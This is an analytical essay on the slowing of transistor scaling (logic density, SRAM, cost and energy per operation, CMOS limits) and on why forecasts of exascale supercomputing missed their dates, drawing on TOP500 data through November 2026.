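Computing power can grow even if transistors do not improve, because a machine can use more chips. Doubling the budget buys up to twice the computing power, provided that software can divide the work among the chips.

Computing power can keep growing even when one component nearly stops improving, and something like this had already happened by the late 2010s. According to *Scenario Magazine*, the performance of a single processor core was growing by only 3.5% a year in 2018, while the top supercomputers were improving by about 40% a year. The gap came partly from better chips and accelerators and partly from larger machines.

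Veedrac estimated that a $10 billion budget might buy 100,000 silicon wafers at $20,000 each, with four-fifths of the money left for other components. Cerebras, which makes a single processor out of each whole wafer, had discussed training very large AI models on 1,000 of its machines, so this would be a hundred times as many. The distance between chips would not soon become a problem for AI either. Veedrac estimated that a computer would have to be about the size of the moon before signals between neighbouring parts took longer than those between neighbouring neurons.

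Chips could become cheaper if transistors stopped shrinking. Factories would no longer become obsolete every few years, so manufacturers that had paid off their equipment could sell chips at closer to running cost. But this gain would come only once, and it would depend on competition pushing prices down.

Specialised designs raise the performance of each chip. Veedrac conceded that much of the recent progress in AI hardware came from a one-time move away from general-purpose chips, and Shalf described the gain from GPUs the same way. Borkar saw another possible gain in using more of each machine's theoretical peak. On average, leading supercomputers achieved 72% of that peak on Linpack but only 2.3% on the harder HPCG benchmark. Raising the HPCG figure from about 2% to 4% would double useful performance without any new transistors. Designers do not seem to have made this improvement. Relative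 to its Linpack score, LineShine's HPCG score is only about a third of what Borkar's averages imply.

Money and electricity limit how far computing power can grow through scale alone. If chips stop improving per dollar and per watt, a thousandfold rise in performance needs a thousand times as much of both. Veedrac cited an estimated cost of $500 million for the American supercomputer Aurora, so a thousand such machines would cost $500 billion. If each drew 20 megawatts, the low end of the hoped-for range for exascale that Simon cited, together they would draw 20 gigawatts.

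Spending also cannot outgrow the economy forever. If an industry's spending starts at a thousandth of the economy and grows by 40% a year while the economy grows by 3%, it would equal the whole economy in about 23 years. Higher spending can therefore cover a gap of a decade or so between silicon and a successor, but it cannot replace technical progress indefinitely.

### Where the two cases part

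- **Shrinking:** whether transistors are still getting smaller and denser at close to the old rate, and how many years of stacking could follow.
- **Energy:** whether operations per joule keep improving once transistors contribute little. Neither Veedrac nor Keller gives a strong reason to think so.
- **Succession:** whether a replacement for silicon can arrive in time, given Shalf's ten-year lead from laboratory to production, and whether a late one matters if stacking and scale fill the gap.
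- **Specialisation:** whether accelerators and low-precision arithmetic are a single gain or the first of several.
- **Money and power:** how long buyers can keep increasing both.
- **Measure:** whether growth in cheap, low-precision operations counts, or only growth in double-precision performance.

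## How far the shrinking of transistors has slowed

Transistors are still getting smaller, but far more slowly than Moore's law requires. Logic circuits, which do a chip's calculations, now take about six years to double in density instead of two. On-chip memory cells stayed the same size from 2020 to 2025, and transistors have stopped getting cheaper.

TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, publishes the most complete series of figures. These are the company's claims about its own products, often prefixed with "up to", so they are more likely to overstate progress than understate it.

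### Logic density

TSMC says its 7-nanometre node, N7, has three times the logic density of the 16-nanometre N16, which came about three years earlier. That is slightly faster than Moore's law. Later gains were smaller. N3 offered 1.6 to 1.7 times the logic density of N5, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node*. N2 offers 1.2 times the density of N3E, a slightly relaxed version of N3, and TSMC promises that A14, its "1.4-nanometre" node, will offer a little over 1.2 times the density of N2.

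| Step | Interval | Logic density | Growth per year | Moore's law over the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | About 3 years, to 2018 | 3× | 44% | 2.8× |
| N5 to N3 | About 2.5 years, to late 2022 | 1.6–1.7× | 21–24% | 2.4× |
| N3E to N2 | 2 years, to late 2025 | 1.2× | 10% | 2× |
| N2 to A14 | 2–3 years, to 2028 | Just over 1.2× | 6–9% | 2–2.8× |

If N3E has 1.6 times the density of N5, logic density rose 1.9-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, or about 13% a year. Under Moore's law, it would have risen 6.7-fold.

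Node names overstate this progress. If they were actual lengths, going from "5" to "2" nanometres would fit 6.25 times as many transistors in the same area, more than three times the real gain. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* cites estimates by the analysis firm TechInsights of about 313 million transistors per square millimetre for N2, or one transistor for each square about 57 nanometres wide. Transistors are even further apart on finished chips. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate a spacing of about 100 nanometres for Nvidia's H100, a GPU with 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres.

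### On-chip memory

Processors keep the data they use most in SRAM, a fast on-chip memory that typically stores each bit in six transistors. At the 2022 IEDM, a conference on transistor technology, TSMC reported that an SRAM cell in N3E covers 0.021 square micrometres, the same area as in N5. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) concluded that SRAM scaling appeared to have collapsed, while logic scaling roughly followed its historical trend.

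N2 did not shrink the cell either. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* listed a smaller cell of 0.0175 square micrometres for N2, but TSMC's *Memory* gives 0.021 again. N2 still stores 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, 1.1 times as much as the previous node, because TSMC improved the design of the memory block. This kind of gain soon runs out, because cells of 0.021 square micrometres could store at most 47.6 megabits per square millimetre even if they filled the whole block, and N2 is already at about four-fifths of that limit. IEEE Spectrum (2025) reported that Intel's 18A node has the same cell size and density.

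Cell area should start shrinking again in 2028 with TSMC's A14 process. TSMC's paper for the December 2026 IEDM gives a cell area below 0.017 square micrometres, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026). That is a 19% reduction in eight years.

When memory does not shrink, the whole chip shrinks less. Suppose logic and SRAM each take up half of a chip, and a new node packs logic 1.6 times as densely but leaves SRAM unchanged. The chip shrinks to 81% of its former area, so its density rises only 1.23-fold. TSMC's figures for a typical mix of circuits show the same effect, with density rising 1.3-fold from N5 to N3E and 1.15-fold from N3E to N2. The combined increase is 1.5-fold in five and a half years, and at that rate density takes more than nine years to double.

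### Cost per transistor

In the industry's first decades, each new node doubled transistor density, and the cost per transistor fell by 20% to 30% a year, according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. That rate of decline is about what Moore's law implies if the cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon hardly changes.

The decline in the cost of a transistor seems to have ended at the 28-nanometre node, which reached production around 2011. Zvi Or-Bach argued this in 2014, and later reported that Milind Shah of Google had confirmed it in a course at the 2023 IEDM, saying that the cost used to fall by 30% with each generation but had been flat since 28 nanometres. Or-Bach runs a company that promotes stacked chips as an alternative to shrinking, so he has an interest in the claim. Google buys advanced chips and has less reason to exaggerate.

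The cost per transistor may now be rising. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that manufacturing a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at N5 and will cost about $11 at A16, TSMC's newest node. The estimates depend on assumed wafer prices and yields (the share of chips that work), and Bajarin is more confident that costs are rising than in the exact figures. One reason for the increase is that factories have become more expensive, with capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costing about $16 billion at N5 and $28 to $30 billion at N2 and A16.

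That alone cannot explain the whole rise. On TSMC's density figures, a doubling of cost per transistor from N5 to A16 means that a square millimetre of working silicon became more than three times as expensive. Capital costs did not quite double, so lower yields and higher wafer prices would have to account for the rest. Wafer prices could rise by up to 20% in 2027, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026). A 20% increase would more than cancel N2's 15% gain in chip density over N3E.

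### Energy per operation

Growth in energy efficiency has slowed less. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the number of operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and every 2.7 years after that, a fall in annual growth from 59% to 29%. The efficiency of GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic grew at the slower rate for the 15 years before 2023.

Better transistors account for a shrinking share of the gains in GPU efficiency. At the same speed, TSMC's N7 used 55% less power than N16, so it did 2.2 times as much work per joule. N2 uses 30% less power than the 3-nanometre node before it, or offers a 15% gain in speed instead, and A14 should use 25% to 30% less power than N2. The steps to N2 and A14 each yield 1.3 to 1.4 times the work per joule, compared with about 2.7 times per generation under Dennard scaling. That is roughly 10% to 20% a year, so the rest must come from better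 chip design if GPUs are to keep improving by 29% a year.

Slower growth in density makes heat easier to manage. A14 fits about 20% more transistors in the same area, and each uses at least 25% less power, so a chip running at the old clock speed produces 10% to 16% less heat per square millimetre. Heat becomes a problem again if the designer uses the new transistors to raise the speed.

### The nodes of late 2026

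TSMC began volume production of N5 in 2020 and N3 in late 2022. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025) confirms that N2 followed in the fourth quarter of 2025. New nodes now arrive every two and a half to three years instead of every two. The longer wait explains only a small part of the slowdown. If each node still doubled density and a new one arrived every two and a half years, density would grow 32% a year.

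| Company | Main node in production | Estimated logic density (million per mm²) | Improved version | Next full node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | N2, since 2025 | 313 | A16, late 2026 | A14, 2028 |
| Intel | 18A | 238 | 18A-P, in risk production by June 2026 | 14A |
| Samsung | SF2, since 2025 | 231 | SF2P, 2026 | 1.4-nanometre, 2029 |

The density estimates depend on an assumed mix of circuits, so they are only roughly comparable between companies. Semiconductor Engineering's *VLSI 2026* reports that 18A-P has reached risk production, the trial manufacturing that comes before full volume. Samsung's dates come from 권 (2026), *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁*, and put its 1.4-nanometre node four years after its first 2-nanometre one.

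In November 2026, TSMC released a nearly final design kit for A14, the files customers need to start designing chips for the node (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*). A14 offers 14% more speed or 23% less power than N2P, an improved N2, which is a smaller advantage than it has over N2 itself.

Many customers will stay with the 2-nanometre family for years. TSMC plans a last version, N2U, for 2028, which is 4% faster than N2P or uses 10% less power. Its main attraction is that customers can reuse their N2P designs without major changes.

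Roadmaps disagree about what comes next. The 2022 edition of IEEE's device roadmap, which Epoch AI quotes, forecast that the shrinking of a chip's basic dimensions would "slow down and saturate around 2028". It projected that gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next, would fall only from 48 nanometres at the 3-nanometre node to 38 in 2037. The Belgian research centre imec is more optimistic, at least in how it names future nodes. Wccftech reported in May 2026 that imec's roadmap has nodes below "1 nanometre" from 2034 and a "0.2-nanometre" node in the 2040s.

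### What still delivers gains

Part of the improvement comes from changing the transistor's shape. Current flows through a channel, and an electrode called the gate switches it on and off. In the FinFET transistors of the 2010s, the gate touched the channel on three sides. All three companies' 2-nanometre-class nodes use gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate completely surrounds a stack of thin horizontal channels and controls the current more tightly, as TechSpot explains.

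Tighter gate control reduces leakage, which had stopped voltages from falling in the 2000s. The H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts at the leakage Ho and colleagues cite for older, flat transistors, but only about a hundredth of a watt at a leakage measured on FinFETs. Little room for further improvement is left, however. At room temperature, cutting the current tenfold requires changing the gate voltage by at least 60 millivolts, however good the gate is. The National Research Council's figure in 2011 was about 100 millivolts, and research transistors IBM presented in 2026 needed about 70.

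A16 moves the power wires to the back of the chip and connects them directly to the transistors, as 황 (2026) describes in *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망*. Older chips carry power and signals in the same layers of wiring on the front, where the wires crowd each other and the voltage drops on its way to the transistors. *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (VLSI Symposium, 2026) gives A16's gains over N2P as 8% to 10% more speed or 15% to 20% less power, plus 8% to 10% more density.

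A16 has the same gate density as N2P, so its transistors are no smaller, despite the "1.6-nanometre" name. Moving the power wires is also an improvement that can be made only once, and the extra design effort is worthwhile mainly for large chips that use a lot of power. IT之家 reports that Nvidia will be the first customer and that Apple may skip the node.

Stacking transistors on top of one another could shrink circuits further. Samsung and Intel have both built stacked transistors in research devices, with gate pitches of 42 and 45 nanometres. According to eeNews Europe, imec calculates that this kind of stacking could make SRAM over 40% smaller than with A14-type transistors. That would be a much bigger step than A14 itself, but neither Samsung nor Intel has put stacked transistors into production.

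Whole chips can be stacked too. According to Semicon Leaders Asia, TSMC plans to offer A14 chips bonded on top of other A14 chips in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit area as stacks of N2 chips. Kioxia and Sandisk have bonded two flash memory arrays of 218 layers each and are aiming for more than 1,000 layers. DRAM has been hard to stack, but Samsung has built it with 16 tiers of cells.

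Finer lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light, helps as well. The size of the smallest printable feature is proportional to the light's wavelength, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, while older machines use 193-nanometre light. TSMC first used EUV in volume production for N7+, where it reduced the number of patterning steps. Gate pitch is probably limited by the room each transistor needs for its contacts and insulation rather than by lithography, since a single EUV exposure can print lines much closer together than 48 nanometres.

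### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin this is

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10^−21 joules

(Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10^−21, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but their ranges are too wide for this to matter.)

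The H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so each operation takes 7 × 10^−13 joules. That is about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit, but each operation involves many bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit multiplier needs at least 300 transistors and that about a tenth of them switch in each operation. A 16-bit multiplier needs roughly 16 times as many transistors, so about 480 switch. If every switch erases one bit, the minimum for the operation is 1.4 × 10^−18 joules, and the H100 uses about 500,000 times that.

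This gap cannot close completely. A transistor that stored bits with only the minimum energy would constantly make errors because of random heat motion, and reliable storage takes perhaps 10 to 100 times as much. Sending signals along wires also takes energy.

### The energy limit of CMOS

Ho and colleagues made their estimate at Epoch AI. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

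energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

For each quantity, they gave a range of values that a fully optimised CMOS chip might reach for 4-bit operations. The midpoints here are halfway along each range on a logarithmic scale.

| Quantity | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules | 1.7 × 10^−19 |
| N, switches (and wires charged) per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
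| C, wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^−11 to 2 × 10^−10 farads | 6.3 × 10^−11 |
| L, length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 49 |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.24 |

At the midpoints, switching uses 5.2 × 10^−17 joules and the wires use 5.5 × 10^−17 joules, so neither dominates. Capacitance is the hardest of these quantities to improve. Industry roadmaps published between 2007 and 2022 all put it at about 2 × 10^−10 farads per metre, the top of the range.

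Drawing random values from the ranges many times gave a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so this equals 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

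If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years from the H100's release in 2022, it will reach the central estimate around 2043 and the two ends of the range around 2037 and 2049. New nodes now contribute 10% to 20% a year, and at that rate the 207-fold gain needed to reach the central estimate would take about 30 to 55 years.

Newer chips are still far below the limit. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second at 1,000 watts, which makes it 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 but a factor of about 130 below the 16-bit limit. Its successor, Rubin, reaches 50 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second. If it draws about 2,000 watts, its efficiency is a factor of 190 below the 4-bit limit. These are peak ratings, and AI training typically achieves 20% to 70% of the peak, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*.

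The B200 also casts doubt on the conversion between precisions. It performs only four times as many operations at 4 bits as at 16 bits, while the square rule predicts 16 times as many. Using the B200's ratio instead would make the room left at 16 bits about four times larger than Ho and colleagues calculated.

A test circuit in TSMC's 2-nanometre process comes much closer to the limit, within a factor of about 20, at up to 2.3 × 10^14 low-precision integer operations per joule. The circuit is a small block that calculates inside its memory, a design that Ho and colleagues left out of their definition of CMOS, and it does not have to do everything a GPU does. Still, its efficiency suggests that a GPU uses much of its energy for data movement and control rather than arithmetic. The estimate also leaves out reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits and so could in principle go below Landauer's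 minimum.

### The limit on GPU performance

Epoch AI's earlier forecast, by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu in 2022, is less reliable. Its predicted plateau of 10^14 to 10^15 32-bit operations per second depends on transistors shrinking to the model's estimated limit of about 0.7 to 3 nanometres. The model takes transistor size from the name of the process node. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu argued that this was reasonable because the sizes in node names had fallen along with the smallest dimension of a transistor in the past.

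That relationship is a weak basis for estimating a physical limit. Node names went from 5 to 2 nanometres while logic density less than doubled, and a "2-nanometre" node has gates nearly 50 nanometres apart. The model's median date for the size limit, 2030, is therefore a forecast of when the names will reach that limit, rather than the transistors themselves. Even for the names, 2030 looks early, because imec does not expect names below 1 nanometre until 2034.

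The model also assumes that designers will keep adding cores until the number of transistors per core is about as low as in any past GPU. That minimum was 600,000, or 2.4 million in GPUs for AI. Nvidia has instead increased the number per core. The H100 has 16,896 cores and 4.7 million transistors per core, partly because the chip also contains the matrix circuits that the model excludes.

GPUs have nevertheless reached the low end of the predicted plateau. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card from 2025, has a peak of about 1.05 × 10^14 32-bit operations per second. The forecast will clearly be wrong if ordinary 32-bit performance passes 10^15. If performance levels off before then, it may be because Nvidia prefers to use its transistors for AI arithmetic.

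### Which premises hold up

| Quantity | Earlier rate | Recent rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic density | +41% a year | +13% a year from 2020 to 2025, then 6–9% | Slowed |
| SRAM cell area | Fell with each node | Unchanged from N5 to N2, 19% smaller in A14 | Stopped, due to resume |
| Cost per transistor | −20% to −30% a year | Flat since 28 nanometres, probably rising since N5 | Stopped |
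| Work per joule, from transistors alone | 2.7× per generation | 1.3–1.4× per full node | Slowed |
| Time between nodes | 2 years | 2.5–3 years | Slightly longer |

Shalf was right that Moore's law would slow, but his forecast that it would flatten by 2025 was too early. TSMC attributes A14's gains to smaller dimensions, so shrinking seems only to have paused at A16. If the 2022 roadmap is right about 2028, however, A14 could be one of the last nodes to shrink much in the ordinary way.

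The economic argument for a stall has gained more support because the cost per transistor has stopped falling, but demand remains. Bajarin thinks that rising costs might otherwise have forced a much broader pause, but that AI companies earn enough from each chip to pay for more expensive transistors. Continued shrinking now depends more on a small group of customers than it did when every new node made chips cheaper for everyone.

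The optimists, Veedrac and Keller, were right that physics leaves room for improvement but overestimated how fast engineers would use it. A14 should reach about 380 million transistors per square millimetre in 2028, whereas the roadmap Veedrac relied on implied a billion by then. The 50-fold shrink Keller's team thought possible would take about 33 years at the average rate since 2020, instead of 11. King Liu's mixed forecast of slower sideways shrinking and a rising cost per transistor fits the figures better than either.

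## When exascale was forecast, when it came and why it slipped

In 2022, the American supercomputer Frontier became the first to pass 10^18 FLOP/s (exascale) on the TOP500's Linpack ranking. At the pace of the 2000s, supercomputers would have reached exascale in 2019, about three years earlier. If their speed had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, they would have reached it in 2024.

### What forecasters expected

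Simon helped organise the first American meetings on exascale in 2006. He told Bashor that the organisers did not originally want to use the name "exascale", because they saw the subject as a set of technical problems. Ray Orbach, who headed the Department of Energy's Office of Science, thought Congress would find the name easier to understand and support. Simon came to think the name was a mistake, since a programme that produced good science but no exaflop/s machine would look like a failure.

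In 2008, Peter Kogge led a study of exascale computing for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The study group looked for a design that could reach exascale by 2015 on about 20 megawatts, and found none. Its most aggressive design needed about 67 megawatts, or 15 gigaflop/s (15 × 10^9 FLOP/s) per watt.

Hans Meuer, a co-founder of the TOP500, was more optimistic. In 2012 he told a meeting at the House of Lords to expect exascale by 2019, according to Computer Weekly's *Supercomputers will reach 'exascale' speeds within decade*. He extrapolated from the record speed, which was doubling every 13.2 months, or growing 1.88-fold a year. The fastest machine ran at 10.5 petaflop/s at the end of 2011, so exascale needed a 95-fold rise, which would take 7.2 years at that rate, until early 2019. He warned, however, that nobody knew when Moore's law would end. He also forecast that all 500 machines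 on the list would pass one petaflop/s within ten years, and they did so in seven.

The official American target date for exascale was first 2018 and then 2020, according to an undated article in The Next Platform. The Department of Energy's Exascale Computing Project then moved it to 2023–2025. The project also defined the goal by useful work instead of Linpack. The machine had to solve scientific problems 50 times faster than the 20-petaflop/s systems of the day, on 20 to 30 megawatts, with faults that needed a user's attention only about once a week.

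| Forecast or target | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA study, 2008 | Not by 2015 on 20 megawatts | Correct |
| First US target | 2018 | Four years too early |
| Second US target | 2020 | Two years too early |
| Meuer, 2012 | 2019 | Three years too early |
| Simon, 2013 | Not by November 2019 | Correct |
| Dongarra, 2015 | 2022 | Correct |
| Exascale Computing Project | 2023–2025 | One to three years too late |
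| The Next Platform, June 2019 | 2021 | About a year too early |

Dongarra's forecast was the most precise, and he based it on when the money would be available instead of extending a line.

### The bet

Scientific Computing World's *Contrary bets on a computational future* reports that Simon and Lippert first bet $1,000 and doubled the stake at a conference in Hamburg in June 2011. At the time, most people in the field expected an exascale machine by 2019.

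Simon won easily. At the deadline in November 2019, the fastest machine on the list, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, ran at 148.6 petaflop/s, 15% of the target. A month later, HPCwire's *What does 2020 look like to you?* (2019) still described the first three American exascale machines as contracts that the manufacturer Cray had won.

The result depended on counting only double-precision operations. Summit had already peaked at 1.13 × 10^18 operations per second in 2018 while training a neural network on climate data, according to Berkeley Lab, but those were low-precision operations, which the Linpack rules exclude.

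Some of Simon's supporting predictions were wrong, including that a Linpack run at exascale would take five or six days. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, gives the size of LineShine's test as 37.6 million equations. Solving them takes 3.6 × 10^22 operations, or four and a half hours at the machine's measured speed. The matrix fills 11.3 of LineShine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory, so a problem large enough to run much longer would not have fitted. Simon had complained that memory was growing more slowly than arithmetic speed, which also kept the benchmark short.

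A more important mistake was his view that energy efficiency was "maxed out". Over the next decade, the efficiency of the leading machines rose more than twentyfold.

### The exascale machines

| Machine | Country | First list above one exaflop/s | Linpack score, November 2026 (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | United States | June 2022 | 1.353 |
| Aurora | United States | June 2024 | 1.012 |
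| El Capitan | United States | November 2024 | 1.809 |
| JUPITER | Germany | November 2025 | 1.000 |
| LineShine | China | June 2026 | 2.198 |

According to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), JUPITER was the first exascale system on the list outside the United States. It is at Jülich, the centre Lippert headed when he made the bet, and it reached exascale six years after the deadline.

China probably had an exascale machine before Frontier. *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing* (Morgan, 2026) describes two Chinese machines that their owners never submitted to the TOP500: OceanLight, with a theoretical peak of about 1.5 exaflop/s, and Tianhe-3A, with 2.05. OceanLight was running scientific programs by 2021. Its predecessor, TaihuLight, achieved 74% of its peak on Linpack, and the same share would give OceanLight 1.1 exaflop/s. Exascale would then have arrived about a year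 before Frontier, which is still later than Lippert forecast.

LineShine is unusual because it has no separate accelerators. Each of its processors has 304 cores with built-in circuits for matrix arithmetic. Its developers started work on the hardware in 2023 and took about three years. Dongarra writes that they have not said who manufactures the processor or on what process node. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the machine's success came from smaller transistors.

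LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts and achieves 52 gigaflop/s per watt, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). If all 45,360 processors run at their rated 690 watts, they use 31 megawatts, about three quarters of the total. The rest goes to other parts of the machine, such as the network and external memory.

The ranking changes at lower precision. El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflop/s on the mixed-precision version of Linpack, ahead of Aurora with 11.6, Frontier with 11.4 and LineShine with 7.9.

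### Where Frontier falls between the extrapolations

In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer was Titan, another Oak Ridge machine, at 17.59 petaflop/s. Exascale was 56.9 times faster. The waiting time in years is ln(56.9), or 4.04, divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Growth rate | Factor per year | Years from Titan | Exascale date |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500 before 2013 | 1.87 | 6.5 | Spring 2019 |
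| Doubling every 18 months | 1.59 | 8.7 | Mid-2021 |
| Actual growth | 1.53 | 9.6 | Mid-2022 |
| Doubling every two years | 1.41 | 11.7 | Mid-2024 |
| TOP500 after 2013 | 1.40 | 12.0 | Late 2024 |

Exascale also looks more or less late depending on which version of Moore's law a forecaster used. In June 2019, The Next Platform wrote that the "Moore's Law line" was at nearly 500 petaflop/s by then and would reach an exaflop/s by September 2020. That is a doubling in about 15 months, faster than any usual version of the law. Frontier reached an exaflop/s almost two years later than that line predicted, but about as much earlier than a doubling every two years would have predicted.

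The record speed rises in jumps, because one machine can hold first place for years. It rose from 33.9 petaflop/s in June 2013 to 122 in June 2018, or 29% a year. In the next four years it grew by at least 69% a year to pass one exaflop/s. Most of the delay in reaching exascale therefore built up in the mid-2010s, and the faster growth after 2018 recovered some of it. Growth has slowed again since Frontier, the first exascale machine. LineShine is at most 2.2 times as fast as Frontier, a gain of no more than 22% a year over four years.

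### The break in TOP500 growth

Strohmaier told Data Center Knowledge that performance had grown by about 80% a year until June 2013. Growth then fell suddenly to about 40% a year in all parts of the list. Growth in the performance of the last-place machine had already slowed around 2008.

Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, looked for the cause by examining the number of processors in a machine and the speed of each processor separately. They used only new systems without accelerators or other special processors.

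| Growth per year | Until 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors per machine | 1.29 | 1.07 |
| Linpack speed per processor | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Product | 1.87 | 1.55 |

Processors kept improving at the same rate, because extra cores made up for cores that had stopped getting faster, but machines grew in size more slowly. In each period, the product of these two growth rates matches the growth of the TOP500 list, which Strohmaier and colleagues put at a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008 and, for the machine in last place, 1.55 afterwards.

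The straight-line forecasts were weak because anyone who extended the line to exascale was assuming, probably without noticing, that buyers would keep paying for machines with more processors. Over 11 years, growth of 1.45 times a year makes each processor 60 times as fast, and growth of 1.29 times a year multiplies the number of processors by 16. Together they give the thousandfold rise that forecasters had come to expect. But a machine with 16 times as many processors costs roughly 16 times as much and uses roughly 16 times as much power, unless each processor becomes cheaper or uses less power.

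The slowdown is probably not a quirk of Linpack, because the benchmark appears to track real work well. Strohmaier and colleagues compared the fastest machines with winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific programs on supercomputers. From 1993 to 2014, the speed of the winning programs grew by a factor of 1.85 a year and that of the fastest machines by 1.89. The programs ran at about half the Linpack speed on average.

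The list is also biased because internet and cloud companies submit ordinary server farms that do no scientific computing. In June 2019 The Next Platform complained that these systems probably made the slowdown look smaller than it was for scientific machines.

### The November 2026 list

Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that only 27 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 list are new, the fewest in the list's history. Until about 2012, an average of 190 systems were new every six months, enough to replace the equivalent of the whole list in 16 months. At the present rate that would take more than nine years. The decline began before 2026. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) called the November 2025 list the weakest for new machines since the publication began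 tracking them in June 2024.

The combined performance of the 500 machines rose by 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). That pace would give growth of 9% a year, but six months is too short to judge by because the total jumps whenever a very large machine joins. Balci's *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) gives 14.99 exaflop/s for November 2025, so the total grew by 31% in a year. LineShine alone supplied nearly half of that increase. Since June 2019, when the total was 1.56 exaflop/s, growth has averaged 41% a year, almost exactly the rate that Strohmaier reported for the years after the break.

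The gap between the top and the bottom of the list is growing, which that average doesn't show. The five exascale machines now supply 38% of the total. The performance needed to make the list has risen from about one petaflop/s in June 2019 to 2.857 now, or only about 15% a year, compared with 90% before 2008. Ordinary supercomputing centres have fallen much further behind the old trend than the national laboratories.

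Part of the explanation may be that new hardware is going to AI data centres. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the shortage of new systems to demand from these centres, most of which never appear on the list.

### Power per operation

Simon expected a delay mainly because of electricity, and the efficiency of later machines lets us test this. The last column shows how much power an exascale machine would have drawn at each machine's efficiency.

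| Machine, year it took first place | Power (megawatts) | Gigaflop/s per watt | Megawatts per exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, 2012 | Just over 8 | 2.2 | 460 |
| TaihuLight, 2016 | 15.3 | 6.1 | 165 |
| Fugaku, 2020 | 28.3 | 15 | 68 |
| Frontier, 2022 | 29 | 47 | 21 |
| El Capitan, 2024 | 30 | 61 | 16 |
| LineShine, 2026 | 42.2 | 52 | 19 |

The power figures for TaihuLight, Fugaku and Frontier come from Dongarra. His figure for Frontier may be too high for a Linpack run, because he gives 36 megawatts for El Capitan, while TOP500's reported efficiency implies 30. Frontier was therefore probably somewhat more efficient than the table shows.

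In a widely read 2013 article, The Register calculated that Titan's technology would need 144 megawatts at exascale. It had multiplied Titan's 8 megawatts by 18, but exascale is 57 times Titan's speed, so the correct figure is about 460 megawatts. The Register's estimate of the electricity bill, $450 million a year, fits that figure much better, working out at about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, or roughly $1 million a year for each megawatt.

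The table strongly supports Simon's argument. The Exascale Computing Project allowed 20 to 30 megawatts. In 2020 an exascale machine as efficient as Fugaku would have drawn more than twice the upper limit, but two years later Frontier stayed within it. Fugaku also shows how far off the DARPA group's goal had been, since it matched the efficiency of the group's 67-megawatt design only five years after the study's target date.

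From Titan to El Capitan, energy efficiency rose by about 32% a year, close to the long-run rate for GPUs. At that pace, doubling the permitted power brings exascale forward by two and a half years, so the date depended heavily on the power limit that the machines' owners had set.

Efficiency gains have since become rarer among the largest machines. LineShine is less efficient than El Capitan, which is two years older. The most efficient system in June 2026, a small French machine called KAIROS, reached 73 gigaflop/s per watt. The three most efficient systems were the same as six months before, and all use Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, as JUPITER does.

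### Intel and Aurora

Aurora was meant to arrive first. It was originally planned as a 180-petaflop/s machine for 2018, with a processor made on Intel's 10-nanometre node. Intel cancelled that processor in 2017, and the Department of Energy turned Aurora into an exascale machine due in 2021. In 2020 Intel announced that its 7-nanometre node, which it had planned to use for Aurora's accelerators, was also late. TSMC ended up making the accelerators' main computing dies, and Aurora passed one exaflop/s in 2024.

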